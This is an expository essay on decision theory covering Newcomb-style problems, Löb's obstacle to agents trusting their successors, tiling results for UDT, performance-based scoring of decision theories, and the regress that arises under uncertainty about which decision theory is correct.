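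This is partly a proposal about how to use a word, and Parfit could decline it. Yudkowsky and Soares also make the practical argument that committing oneself in advance takes foresight and can cost money, while an agent that acts as it would have committed to act needs neither. Parfit would grant that this is a reason to want to be such an agent.

The two sides disagree more directly about another of Parfit's cases. A man is enslaved on an island by someone who keeps threatening to blow them both up and who always carries out his threats. The slave makes himself believe that it is rational to ignore threats, and shows that he believes it, which ends his slavery. One day the other man forgets about the change and threatens him again, over a coconut. The former slave refuses and both die. Parfit concludes that refusing was irrational, even though it was rational to acquire the belief. A follower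 of FDT may well reject this verdict, as with blackmail, and then the case is no counterexample to reflective consistency. The robbery is harder to dismiss, because a follower of FDT should take the drug too, unless the robber could see that he would refuse anyway, and he wouldn't have to defend what he did afterwards. He could say that the robbery is an unfair problem because it rewards a state of mind. But the slave's escape also depended on the other man knowing his state of mind, so a defender of reflective consistency needs a definition of fairness that separates the two cases.

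Other philosophers have taken both sides. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes Parfit's conclusion for moral theories. Fullhart's *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (2023) argues that a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. He is writing about direct self-defeat, where people successfully follow a theory and do worse by its own measure, as two copies do when they both defect. He sets aside cases like Parfit's desert, partly because such failures can result merely from limited information or reasoning ability.

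In one of Fullhart's examples, a left-wing nobleman of 20 knows that he will be right-wing by 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he acts on his current preferences at each age, he makes both gifts and they cancel out, although at both ages he would rather make neither than both. At 20 he would gladly install a successor who never gives to the right. Few people would say he should obey his 20-year-old self at 60, because by then he wants different things. CDT looks odder when an agent faces its copy, because the agent wants the same thing before and after the copying. A change in preferences therefore can't justify disregarding what its earlier self wanted it to do.

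### Löb's obstacle

An agent that insists on proof has trouble trusting even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Suppose the agent performs an act only after proving, in some formal system S, that the act is safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it wants a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. For a particular act b, the agent must prove in S:

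If S proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

This is nearly useless because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence X, if S proves "if S proves X, then X", then S already proves X. The proof uses a sentence L that says "if S proves L, then X". Suppose S proves L. Then S also proves that it proves L, and the two together give a proof of X. S is strong enough to check this reasoning, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves X". By assumption, S also proves "if S proves X, then X", so it proves "if S proves L, then X". This last sentence is L, so S proves L and, by the reasoning above, also proves X.

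The agent can therefore prove its guarantee for b only if it can prove that b is safe without the successor's help. If it could prove the guarantee for every act, it could prove every act safe, including the disastrous ones. The agent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker system, which S can prove sound, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than its predecessor's. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 draft.

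### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect that interfering with its successor would bring no improvement; it doesn't have to prove that the successor will choose well. In the paper's terminology, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if the earlier stages of an agent trust the later stages, so that the properties repeat over time. Claims about trust and tiling are always relative to a list of possible modifications.

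They study two versions of UDT. In UDT 1.1 the agent picks its whole policy at once, while in UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, it picks its response to each observation separately. The difference matters when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.1 agent presses green. A UDT 1.0 agent presses red if it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, since at two-thirds the expected payoffs are equal (5 × 2/3 = 10 × 1/3).

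In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to give certain responses to certain observations. Any policy that contains such acts has a counterpart in which the agent only pretends to modify itself but gives the same responses. The first theorem assumes that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, which rules out problems like the alphabetical one. The two policies are then equally good, so an agent that follows UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

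Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and so has no later self to trust. They want theorems that respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent may be unable to predict what its successor will do and has to trust the successor on more general grounds.

UDT 1.0 fits this better because the agent leaves its other choices open. The second theorem shows that an agent following UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying act, given the same fairness assumption and a coordination assumption. Under the coordination assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of that policy's separate responses also looks at least as good. The button case violates this assumption. Demski and colleagues call it bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to assuming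 that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which the theorem was supposed to explain.

The third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five other assumptions:

- Each self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Such an act is worth the same as pretending to perform it when the agent would have given the forced response anyway.
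- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts this will lead to.
- The agent is certain that the response it will pick on its own is also the one that belongs to the best joint plan.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the response to its later calculation as it would by fixing the best response now.

The proof compares making a modification with making none. The second assumption implies that forcing a response is worth no more than the best combination of a present act and a later response. The fifth implies that the agent expects at least as much value from leaving the later response to calculation. The third and fourth ensure that the agent will carry out this calculation anyway, so the modification gains nothing. Here the agent does trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

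The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare the fifth to knowing how good one's next move in chess will be before knowing what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to contradictions unless one restricts them carefully. Self-modification is severely limited, and Demski and colleagues present all their proofs as sketches. The theorems also don't show that the agent's prior is any good, or that followers of another theory would switch to UDT.

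The largest gap concerns agents that haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, in which such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has had no time to think. A commitment that looked good under those early beliefs is hardly worth keeping, so a follower of UDT needs a principled way to decide which of its later conclusions to use.

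Demski and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10, offers $100 and uses a coin of unknown bias. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega's prize depends only on what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the prize depends on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and treat the coin as fair. UDT finds the best policy in both cases when the uncertainty is about coins. Demski and colleagues would like it to treat the results of calculation in the same way, but it isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent has only been thinking. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a version of the third theorem holds for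 such agents under some further conditions on their beliefs.

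## Scoring decision theories by how they perform

An agent can have a bad decision theory and not want to change it, so the theorems about self-modification don't settle whether UDT does well. A performance score would test this from the outside, by running each theory on the same problems and comparing the results. Abram Demski's essay *Coherent care* defines what it means to run a theory on a problem.

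Demski distinguishes three stances on decision theory. On the advice stance, decision theory is the study of good advice for anyone who faces a choice. On the design stance, it is about building decision procedures that choose well. On the naturalist stance, it describes agency as something found in the world, and a good theory helps people understand agency.

Someone who takes the advice stance typically treats a problem as a single decision-point, which consists of a subjective state (the agent's probabilities and utilities, plus causal beliefs if the theory needs them) and a set of available acts. Demski thinks the design stance has a better definition:

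Decision procedure: decision-point → act

Decision problem: decision procedure → world and utility

The problem calls the procedure at one or more decision-points and determines the outcome from the acts it returns, perhaps with some randomness. A procedure's score is its average utility. The outcome can depend on the procedure's acts but not on its code. A predictor may therefore ask what the procedure would do in a situation that never arises, but a billionaire can't reward an agent for deciding alphabetically. He can only reward particular choices, and any procedure that makes those choices gets the reward. This goes some way towards the definition of a fair problem that Yudkowsky and Soares lacked.

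### Which procedures fit which problems

In Demski's version of Transparent Newcomb, the small box always contains money, say the usual $1,000. Omega works out what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was full, and puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if the agent would leave the small box behind.

At the decision-point where the large box is full, CDT and EDT value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only the large one at $1,000,000. Both theories return "take both", so Omega leaves the large box empty. The problem then calls the procedure again with the large box empty, and the agent takes the $1,000. UDT returns "leave the small box" at the first call and collects $1,000,000. If Omega never errs, no procedure collects $1,001,000.

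A supporter of CDT could object that its followers never see a full box, so their answer about one shouldn't count. Demski noticed a similar oddity in the Smoking Lesion, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and for years he set that case aside as badly defined. Schwarz gave smokers an 80% chance of cancer and abstainers 20%. Suppose half the general population smokes, so that 50% get cancer overall. If everyone in that population followed CDT and their genes stayed the same, they would all smoke and 50% of them would get cancer. The 80% figure would then be false, and there would be no abstainers for the 20% figure to describe. If everyone instead followed EDT, believed the figures and abstained, 50% of abstainers would get cancer. The figures can't be true of a population that follows any procedure giving carriers and non-carriers the same answer.

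A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when that procedure faces the problem. Demski defines two versions of this condition.

Observation calibration ties each call to the procedure to an observation, with no memory of earlier calls. The beliefs supplied must equal the true probabilities given that observation, in the worlds that result from running the procedure. Observations with probability zero are exempt. The Smoking Lesion fails this condition, but Transparent Newcomb passes it for CDT. If Omega is infallible, followers of CDT never see a full box, so that observation is exempt. If Omega sometimes errs, those who see a full box correctly believe that it is full.

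Subjective-state calibration instead requires a given state of belief to be accurate across all calls in which the procedure receives it, including calls that Omega makes while imagining the agent. Transparent Newcomb now fails this requirement for CDT, because Omega gives the procedure a firm belief that the box is full and then leaves it empty. Demski repairs this by having Omega imagine an agent who sees what looks like a full box and knows that she may be imaginary.

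This repair can change what CDT recommends. Suppose the agent cares about the money the real agent receives. If her procedure leaves the small box, the problem calls it twice in this state, once in Omega's imagination and once for real, and a simple count gives each a probability of one half. If she is imaginary, leaving the small box causes the real agent to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Leaving is better by

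0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000

so CDT now agrees with UDT. Taking both boxes isn't a stable alternative. Only Omega would ever call a procedure that did so, and a follower of CDT who knew she was imaginary would leave the small box. Demski counts it as a disadvantage that this kind of calibration requires a view on how to count real and imaginary agents.

Calibrated beliefs also remove the disagreement about smoking. EDT needs the probability of cancer given each act, which is undefined for an act that nobody performs. Demski suggests giving every act a tiny chance of happening by accident. If accidents have nothing to do with genes, cancer is 50% likely whether or not the agent smokes. With Schwarz's utilities of 1 for a cigarette and −10 for cancer, smoking has an expected utility of −4 and abstaining −5, so EDT recommends smoking too. Demski concludes that a problem allows a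 fair comparison of two procedures only if it is calibrated for both.

The philosopher David Lewis resisted this kind of restriction. He granted that Newcomb problems can't arise for a fully rational agent who knows herself, but thought decision theory should also cover partly rational agents. Demski thinks Lewis is taking the advice stance here, and replies that designers don't introduce flaws on purpose. But people who want advice often have false beliefs about how they choose, and a score limited to calibrated problems doesn't measure how well a theory serves them. Demski accepts that calibration is often unrealistic, but would give it up only in exchange for guarantees about what agents learn over time.

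### The prior that UDT needs

UDT achieves the best possible score on any observation-calibrated problem if its prior matches the problem's true probabilities. Such a problem uses only the acts that a procedure returns, so the score depends only on the procedure's policy. With the true probabilities as its prior, UDT picks the policy with the highest average score.

However, the problem supplies only decision-points, which contain the agent's current beliefs but not the prior it held before observing anything. The procedure therefore needs its own prior, so "UDT" names a family of procedures, one for each prior. None of them is best on every problem, because the predictors in counterfactual mugging and its No-mega variant call the procedure at the same decision-point, where the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for $100, but reward opposite answers.

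| Answer when Omega asks for $100 | Average in Omega's problem | Average in No-mega's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | $0 |
| Refuse | $0 | $10,000 |

A procedure has to give the same answer to both problems, and UDT's answer depends on which one its prior describes. CDT and EDT refuse in both without needing a prior. Demski says they meet a higher standard because their recommendations depend only on the decision-point.

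He thinks the need for a prior is a minor drawback if the agent already has one, as in many Bayesian models. The drawback is more serious if the agent's basic concepts change between decisions, though storing a revisable prior in the subjective state might help. It is also unclear which mathematical truths the prior should include.

UDT's result also depends on the choice of observation calibration. Demski says that observation calibration favours UDT, while subjective-state calibration favours theories that update. He leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Nearly every subjective-state-calibrated problem can be redescribed as an observation-calibrated one, but redescribing problems in the other direction seems to require limits on what predictors can do. This won't persuade a critic of UDT, because in the extra problems that observation calibration allows, a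 predictor acts on what an agent would do after an observation that may never occur, and the critic doubts that performance in those problems should guide a real choice.

Demski also argues from the naturalist stance that an agent's decisions share a purpose, much as the parts of an animal do, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. One possible test is whether some other procedure would be better for at least one decision-point and worse for none. In counterfactual mugging, paying serves the purpose of an agent who cares about both outcomes of the coin, but not of one who cares only about the real world. Demski sketches a theory, which he calls incomplete, that would allow the second agent to refuse.

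### What the experimenter varies

MacAskill suspected that defenders of FDT and defenders of CDT were partly answering different questions. Cole Wyeth goes further and divides the subject into theories of actions, policies and agents. Action theory is about which act is best when the decision-maker is treated as separate from the rest of the universe. Policy theory is about which policy is best when others may know something about it, as in Newcomb's problem. Agent theory is about which agent is best to build, given that it will be a physical part of the world. Wyeth counts CDT as an action theory and FDT as a policy theory. He thinks we should ultimately use agent theory to choose between CDT and EDT, but nobody has a general version of it.

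Demski says these theories correspond very roughly to his three stances, but he treats the stances as perspectives on a single field. His own score applies to policies, because a problem can't distinguish two programs that make the same choices. A score for agents would also have to cover how a program reaches its choices, including how long it takes.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for others and records the results, though in decision theory the experiments take place in thought. The experimenter also corrects for any false beliefs the agent has, which serves much the same purpose as calibration. Greene shows that the result in Newcomb's problem depends on how one sets up the experiment:

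| What varies | What the experimenter holds fixed | Standard Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Acts | Whatever the act gives no evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
| Decision theories | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box |

Greene therefore thinks that disagreements about Newcomb's problem are about what to vary, rather than how to define expected utility. He favours judging theories by their results because someone arguing from axioms can miss strategies that work. In an example from Schelling, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory recommends picking at random, which succeeds half the time, but most people say "heads" and match much more often.

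This supports paying attention to results, but a supporter of CDT who varies acts does that too. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. On this view, the wealth of one-boxers doesn't count against CDT if they were richer because they faced a full box. Wells also constructs a different problem in which he thinks an argument from wealth succeeds against EDT. Again, whether a full box is an opportunity or a result of how the agent decides depends on whether the experimenter varies acts or theories.

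Greene's earlier dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), contains a possible reason to vary theories. People whose norms serve them badly get negative feedback, so given enough time and variety, norms that reliably succeed should spread. But which norms succeed depends on the norms other people follow. In Wei Dai's mixed population, a few followers of CDT earn more than the followers of UDT they are paired with, so the same feedback would spread CDT, at least at first.

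### A theory enforced across a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, for example through education or regulation, to make people as well off as possible on average. A theory d has the score

E(U(d))

which is the average utility the population would have if an intervention set everyone's decision theory to d. Sjölander represents each agent by a set of background factors that, together with the model's causal equations, determine what she does and what happens to her. EDT picks the act with the best average outcome among people who perform it. CDT picks the act that would have the best average outcome if everyone performed it. Sjölander adds personal decision theory (PDT), which picks the act that the agent expects to be best for her in particular.

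He makes two assumptions:

- Each agent has correct beliefs about the quantities that her theory uses.
- A theory affects an agent's utility only through the act it leads her to choose.

Under these assumptions, he proves that no theory scores higher than PDT, and that CDT scores at least as high as EDT. Followers of PDT each get the most that any available act could give them. Followers of CDT all use the same population averages, so they all choose the same act, which is the best single act for everyone to perform. Followers of EDT also all choose the same act, so they can't do better than followers of CDT.

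Suppose that 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off not smoking, and that everyone has a utility of 1 if they make the better choice and 0 otherwise. Under CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7, while under PDT, each person makes the choice that is better for them and the average is 1.

The proof is sound, but the comparison favours PDT. If beliefs are assumed to be correct, a follower of PDT knows exactly what each act would do for her, whereas a follower of CDT has correct beliefs only about averages. A follower of CDT with the same personal knowledge could use it to make the same choices. Sjölander suspects that some writers may have understood CDT this way all along. PDT's advantage would then come from its followers' better information.

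Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect the agent's theory, because the theory then affects what is in the box as well as the choice. Sjölander takes the case where EDT recommends one box and CDT and PDT recommend two, and assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act. Let Δ be the amount by which enforcing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor guesses two-boxing. CDT scores higher than EDT if

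Δ < small prize ÷ large prize

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.1%. If the predictor detects the agent's theory with 99% accuracy, Δ is 98% and EDT wins easily. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, which enforcement wouldn't change, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. A theory that randomises can sometimes beat both. If the predictor fills the box whenever the chance of two-boxing is below 50%, an agent who takes both boxes 49% of the time averages $1,000,490.

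Sjölander's score also assumes a causal reading of "if", because it measures what enforcing a theory would cause. Suppose people's upbringing affects both which theory they follow and what the predictor guesses, so that 99% of EDT's followers find a full box and only 1% of CDT's followers do. Enforcing a theory on everyone wouldn't change their upbringing, so CDT gets the higher score. But records of past winnings would show that EDT's followers have won far more. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that EDT needs only such records, because one can observe similar agents facing the same problem and estimate the average utility that goes with each decision. A policy-maker who followed EDT could compare theories in the same way and would reject Sjölander's score.

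### Whether "winning" can be the standard

Clifton and DiGiovanni base their doubts about "winning" on four things that people might mean by it.

One criterion is avoiding dominated strategies, meaning plans that the agent is certain are worse for her than some alternative. The usual arguments show that an agent who avoids them behaves as if she maximised expected utility with some prior, but they don't determine which prior she should have or how she should make her decisions. In Newcomb's problem, people dispute which plans are dominated. Greene notes that dominance arguments require the state of the world to be independent of the act, and supporters of CDT and EDT mean different things by independence.

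Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. Some theorems show that agents who keep trying strategies and observing the results will approach the best possible performance. These theorems assume endless chances to try again, so they offer little help with decisions that the agent can't repeat or whose results it never sees.

People also recommend methods that have worked in the past. Past success is a reason to trust a method only if similar mechanisms are at work in the new problem, and the belief that they are needs its own justification. If the justification is that one's way of forming beliefs has worked in the past, that appeal to past success needs to be justified in the same way.

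Finally, some people judge a theory by whether it recommends what intuitively seems right. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this doesn't measure consequences. They conclude that people also need principles they accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor (the preference for simpler hypotheses). Choosing UDT's prior, for example, requires such principles, because we can score the choices that follow from a prior on a given problem, but that score doesn't show which prior an agent should bring to problems it hasn't met.

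The best reply came from a commenter, who argued that winning depends on which possibilities are real. How an agent chooses can affect whether she ever faces a particular choice. If Omega is infallible, someone who would take both boxes on seeing a full large box never sees one, so no one can get the $1,001,000 she hopes for. On this account, winning means doing well in the situations that can arise given how one chooses.

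This is a strong argument against taking both boxes in that version of Transparent Newcomb, because it needs no prior and no weighting of problems. It is weaker if Omega makes mistakes, because with an error rate of 1%, some people who would take both boxes see a full box and leave with $1,001,000. The argument doesn't settle counterfactual mugging, because the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent is disposed to do, so an agent who would pay can lose $100.

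## Uncertainty between decision theories and the regress it starts

None of these standards has settled the dispute, so a person facing Newcomb's problem may have to choose while unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct. She could treat this like any other uncertainty by giving each theory a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) and weighting its advice by that credence.

### Weighting the two theories

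Nozick suggested something close to this in the 1990s. He noticed that people's judgements about Newcomb's problem change with the size of the prizes, and he proposed ranking acts by their "decision-value", a weighted sum of their evidential and causal expected values. But MacAskill (2014) points out in *Normative Uncertainty* that Nozick's weights were not credences. Nozick thought both ways of valuing acts were legitimate, and his weights measured the force of each. That makes decision-value a third theory competing with EDT and CDT.

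MacAskill would rather use credences, because they explain where the weights come from and why one should add the weighted values together. The sum is then an ordinary expected value, taken over theories instead of states of the world:

Value of A = q × (EDT's value for A) + (1 − q) × (CDT's value for A)

Here q is the agent's credence in EDT and 1 − q is her credence in CDT.

Suppose the clear box holds K dollars and the rest of Newcomb's problem is as before, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxing is then ahead by 980,000 − K according to EDT and behind by K according to CDT. The weighted advantage of one-boxing is

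q × (980,000 − K) − (1 − q) × K = 980,000q − K

With the usual K of $1,000, this is positive when q exceeds about 0.1%. An agent can therefore be almost sure that CDT is correct and still take one box, because two-boxing costs her $979,000 if EDT is right, while one-boxing costs her only $1,000 if CDT is right. When K is $490,000, the wrong choice costs her $490,000 under either theory, so she should take one box only if q exceeds 50%.

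### Judgements that follow the stakes

MacAskill adapts two of Nozick's cases to show that people may already reason in this way. Both have the structure of Newcomb's problem, with an extremely reliable predictor, but the prizes include wishes that each save a million children.

| Clear box | Opaque box, if the predictor guessed one-boxing | At stake according to EDT | At stake according to CDT |
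|---|---|---|---|
| A stick of gum | A wish | A million lives | A stick of gum |
| A wish | A wish and a stick of gum | A stick of gum | A million lives |

He finds it clear that one should take one box in the top row and both boxes in the bottom row. Neither theory gives both answers, but the weighting rule does unless the agent is almost completely certain of one theory.

The same thing happens in the Smoking Lesion, where most people agree with CDT that the agent should smoke. MacAskill changes the case so that the gene makes people smoke before they are 35 and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday. A woman who turns 35 tomorrow feels a slight whim to try a cigarette. He thinks she clearly shouldn't, although smoking would cause her no harm and CDT still recommends it.

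MacAskill (2016) argues in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* that this favours the causal approach. If people hedge between the theories, their willingness to take one box in the standard problem is weak evidence for EDT, because its prizes make even a small credence in EDT decisive. A fairer test has equal stakes for both theories, such as $10 in the clear box and $20 or nothing in the opaque one. In his thesis, he reports that he feels almost no pull towards one-boxing in this case, although he used to be a committed one-boxer. He begins to feel it only when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the clear one. With a perfect predictor, someone who follows the weighting rule and has a 5% credence in EDT would switch to one-boxing at that ratio.

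People may make these judgements because they find it hard to believe that their choice has no effect on the boxes, in which case CDT itself would recommend one-boxing when the opaque prize is large enough. MacAskill replies that he would still take one box in the top row of the table if the clear box saved ten thousand children instead of containing gum. But a follower of CDT would do the same if she thought there was more than a 1% chance that her choice determined what was in the opaque box, so this reply works only for people who are almost certain that their choice has no effect. He also gives a less demanding argument based on comparing ordinary cases. People's judgements favour EDT more strongly when the stakes are higher according to EDT relative to CDT, as the weighting rule predicts.

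### Whether the theories share a scale

The formula treats a dollar of value according to EDT as equal to a dollar according to CDT, but the theories' recommendations don't require this. Multiplying all of CDT's values by 1,000 would leave its ranking of acts unchanged, but in the standard problem it would raise the credence in EDT needed for one-boxing from 0.1% to about 50.5%.

MacAskill answers that EDT and CDT give the same expected values in most decisions, where an act is evidence only for what it causes. One can use these cases to fix a common scale and then apply it where the theories disagree. This convention is reasonable, and it is easier to defend for decision theories than for moral theories, which may disagree about what is valuable. A critic can still object that agreement about ordinary choices doesn't show how serious a mistake in Newcomb's problem would be.

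Fixing a common scale is harder with UDT. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin has landed heads, paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing under UDT and $100 less under CDT. But UDT averages over both sides of the coin, so an ordinary gain of $10 after heads counts as $5 under UDT and $10 under CDT. To put ordinary gains on the same scale, we have to double UDT's figure to $9,900. Someone with a credence of 1.5% in UDT and 98.5% in CDT would refuse to pay on the original figures but pay on the adjusted ones. The adjustment is larger for observations with a lower prior probability. If a theory only ranks acts and doesn't measure how much better one is than another, there are no stakes to compare.

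Even with a common scale, a theory the agent hardly believes can determine her choice if enough is at stake. MacAskill et al. (2021), in *The evidentialist's wager*, apply this to an altruist who shares the world with many agents whose choices are correlated with hers. Her one-boxing is good news about what they all do, which raises the stakes according to EDT, but it has no effect on them, so the stakes according to CDT stay the same. The paper concludes that with enough correlated agents she should act as EDT recommends.

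In the standard problem, a credence of 0.01% in EDT is too small to make a lone agent take one box. Suppose instead that there are N agents, including her, who each face their own boxes and always choose alike, and that she cares equally about everyone's money. One-boxing is then better if

0.0001 × N × $979,000 > 0.9999 × $1,000

which is true once N reaches 11. A supporter of CDT might take this as a reason to reject the weighting rule.

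### Doubts about the rule

One alternative to the weighting rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be correct. With $1,000 in the clear box and a credence of 10% in EDT, the weighting rule favours one-boxing by $97,000, while the alternative recommends two-boxing because CDT is more likely.

An agent could be unsure between these rules too. Suppose she has a credence of 40% in the weighting rule and 60% in following the likeliest theory, and takes the second rule to value one-boxing at −$1,000, as CDT does. Weighting the two rules gives one-boxing an advantage of

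0.4 × $97,000 − 0.6 × $1,000 = $38,200

but following the likelier rule means taking both boxes. She now needs a way to choose between these two ways of choosing between rules, and she can doubt that as well. Each approach supports its own answer at the next level up, but bad theories can endorse themselves too, so this doesn't tell her which to trust.

The dispute between causal and evidential reasoning also returns when an agent is uncertain which theory is correct. In a case of MacAskill's, Sophie faces two boxes whose contents will save lives. Her credence is 51% in EDT and 49% in CDT, and she treats typical people's choices in Newcomb problems as evidence about which theory is correct. She considers herself typical, so her own choice will change her credences.

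| | Lives saved, by EDT | Lives saved, by CDT | Credence in EDT after this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 2 million | 2 million | 52% |
| Two boxes | 1 million | 3 million | 40% |

A causal version of the weighting rule uses her present credences, since her choice can't affect which theory is correct. It values two-boxing at 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million lives, so she should take one box. An evidential version uses the credences she would have after choosing. It values two-boxing at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million lives, so she should take both. MacAskill uses this case to counter the argument that one-boxers end up richer, because here following the evidential version predictably saves fewer lives. Since the two versions can disagree, someone who weights EDT against CDT must sometimes decide whether to do the weighting causally or evidentially.

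He considers the regress the most serious objection to his view and replies in two ways. First, the objection proves too much. If it is arbitrary to take account of doubts about decision theories but not doubts about the weighting rule, it is also arbitrary to take account of doubts about what is in the box but not doubts about decision theories. Second, the agent can stop once all the rules she takes seriously recommend the same act, as the causal and evidential versions of the weighting rule nearly always do. If the rules never agree, there may be no fact about which act is most rational. This reply leaves open how often the rules will agree.

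### Deciding how to decide

Economists have studied a similar regress in models of people with limited ability to calculate. It seems inconsistent to assume that such a person can't work out the best act but can work out the best procedure for choosing one. The same problem arises if we assume instead that they can work out the best procedure for choosing procedures.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proposed a way to end the regress. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, describe the agent's situation as a sequence of choices. She can take one of the available acts or do a computation, and after computing she can accept the result or compute again. A driver choosing a route, for example, could set off at once, spend a minute comparing routes, or first consider whether that minute would be well spent.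 Lipman asks whether the sequence of choices reaches a fixed point, where further steps change nothing.

Lipman continues this regress "transfinitely". After levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, he adds a level that takes account of all of them, then further levels above that. The result is a model of all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way she could refine her perceptions. Any further deliberation is already an option in this model, so she can't deliberate outside it. In the model she must choose the option she perceives as best, which may not actually be the best. So an economist can consistently assume that a person of limited rationality chooses the option that looks best to her.

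This result concerns an agent who doesn't know how much to think. An agent who is unsure between EDT and CDT has a further problem, because the theories can disagree about which option is best even after she has finished calculating. She could include every possible calculation among her options and still not know whether to rank those options by the news they bring or by what they cause.

### When the regress converges

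The economist Philip Trammell has proved that uncertainty at every level can still lead to a definite answer. In his framework, the agent takes several evaluators seriously at each level. An evaluator is a rule that looks at the values that the level below assigns to each act and returns a new value. All the values are on one common scale. The theorem says that every act in a finite set ends up with a single value if the evaluators meet these conditions:

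- The agent takes only finitely many evaluators seriously.
- Each evaluator gives every act a value, whatever the values below.
- Small changes in the values below produce only small changes in an evaluator's result.
- When the values below differ, the result lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.
- The same rule is correct at every level, so the agent's credences in the evaluators are also the same at every level.

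Trammell addressed uncertainty about how to respond to risk, and set aside the dispute between CDT and EDT by assuming that the probabilities of states don't depend on the act. One can still apply his method to that dispute by starting from the values the two theories assign, provided that, unlike in Sophie's case, the agent's choice doesn't change her credences.

Consider the advantage of one-boxing in the standard problem, which is $979,000 according to EDT and −$1,000 according to CDT. Suppose there are two evaluators at each level. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to the first value below it and 0.3 to the second, and the second evaluator gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the values below are x and y, the new values differ by

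(0.7x + 0.3y) − (0.3x + 0.7y) = 0.4 × (x − y)

so each level leaves 40% of the previous disagreement.

| Level | First value | Second value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT and CDT | $979,000 | −$1,000 | $980,000 |
| 1 | $685,000 | $293,000 | $392,000 |
| 2 | $567,400 | $410,600 | $156,800 |
| 3 | $520,360 | $457,640 | $62,720 |

After ten levels the difference is about $103. Both values approach $489,000, so the agent should take one box, and she can conclude this without being certain of a particular evaluator.

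The values can converge without favouring either act. With $490,000 in the clear box, the starting values are $490,000 and −$490,000, and the next ones are $196,000 and −$196,000. At every step, one evaluator favours one-boxing and the other favours two-boxing, but both values approach zero, so the two acts are equally good. The agent can't discover this tie by calculating any finite number of steps, but can prove it by working out the limit. Trammell gives a similar example.

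The limit also depends on the evaluators. If the second evaluator used weights of 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the values in this case would approach −$245,000, and the agent should take both boxes. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which evaluators she should take seriously.

### When the disagreement remains

Suppose instead that one evaluator always adopts the higher value below it and the other always adopts the lower. The values in the standard problem then stay at $979,000 and −$1,000 forever. Trammell calls evaluators like these "stubborn", because they don't compromise when the values below them differ.

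Compromise alone isn't enough either. If the evaluators become less willing to compromise at each level, the disagreement might shrink to 3/4 of its previous size at level 1, then to 8/9, then to 15/16, and so on, without ever falling below half its original size. In the standard problem, that half is $490,000. This case violates the condition that the agent has the same credences in the same evaluators at every level. Trammell's second theorem deals with such cases by adding transfinite levels, as Lipman did. If the evaluators at each of these levels also compromise, the disagreement eventually disappears. This theorem requires neither the same credences at every level nor the condition about small changes.

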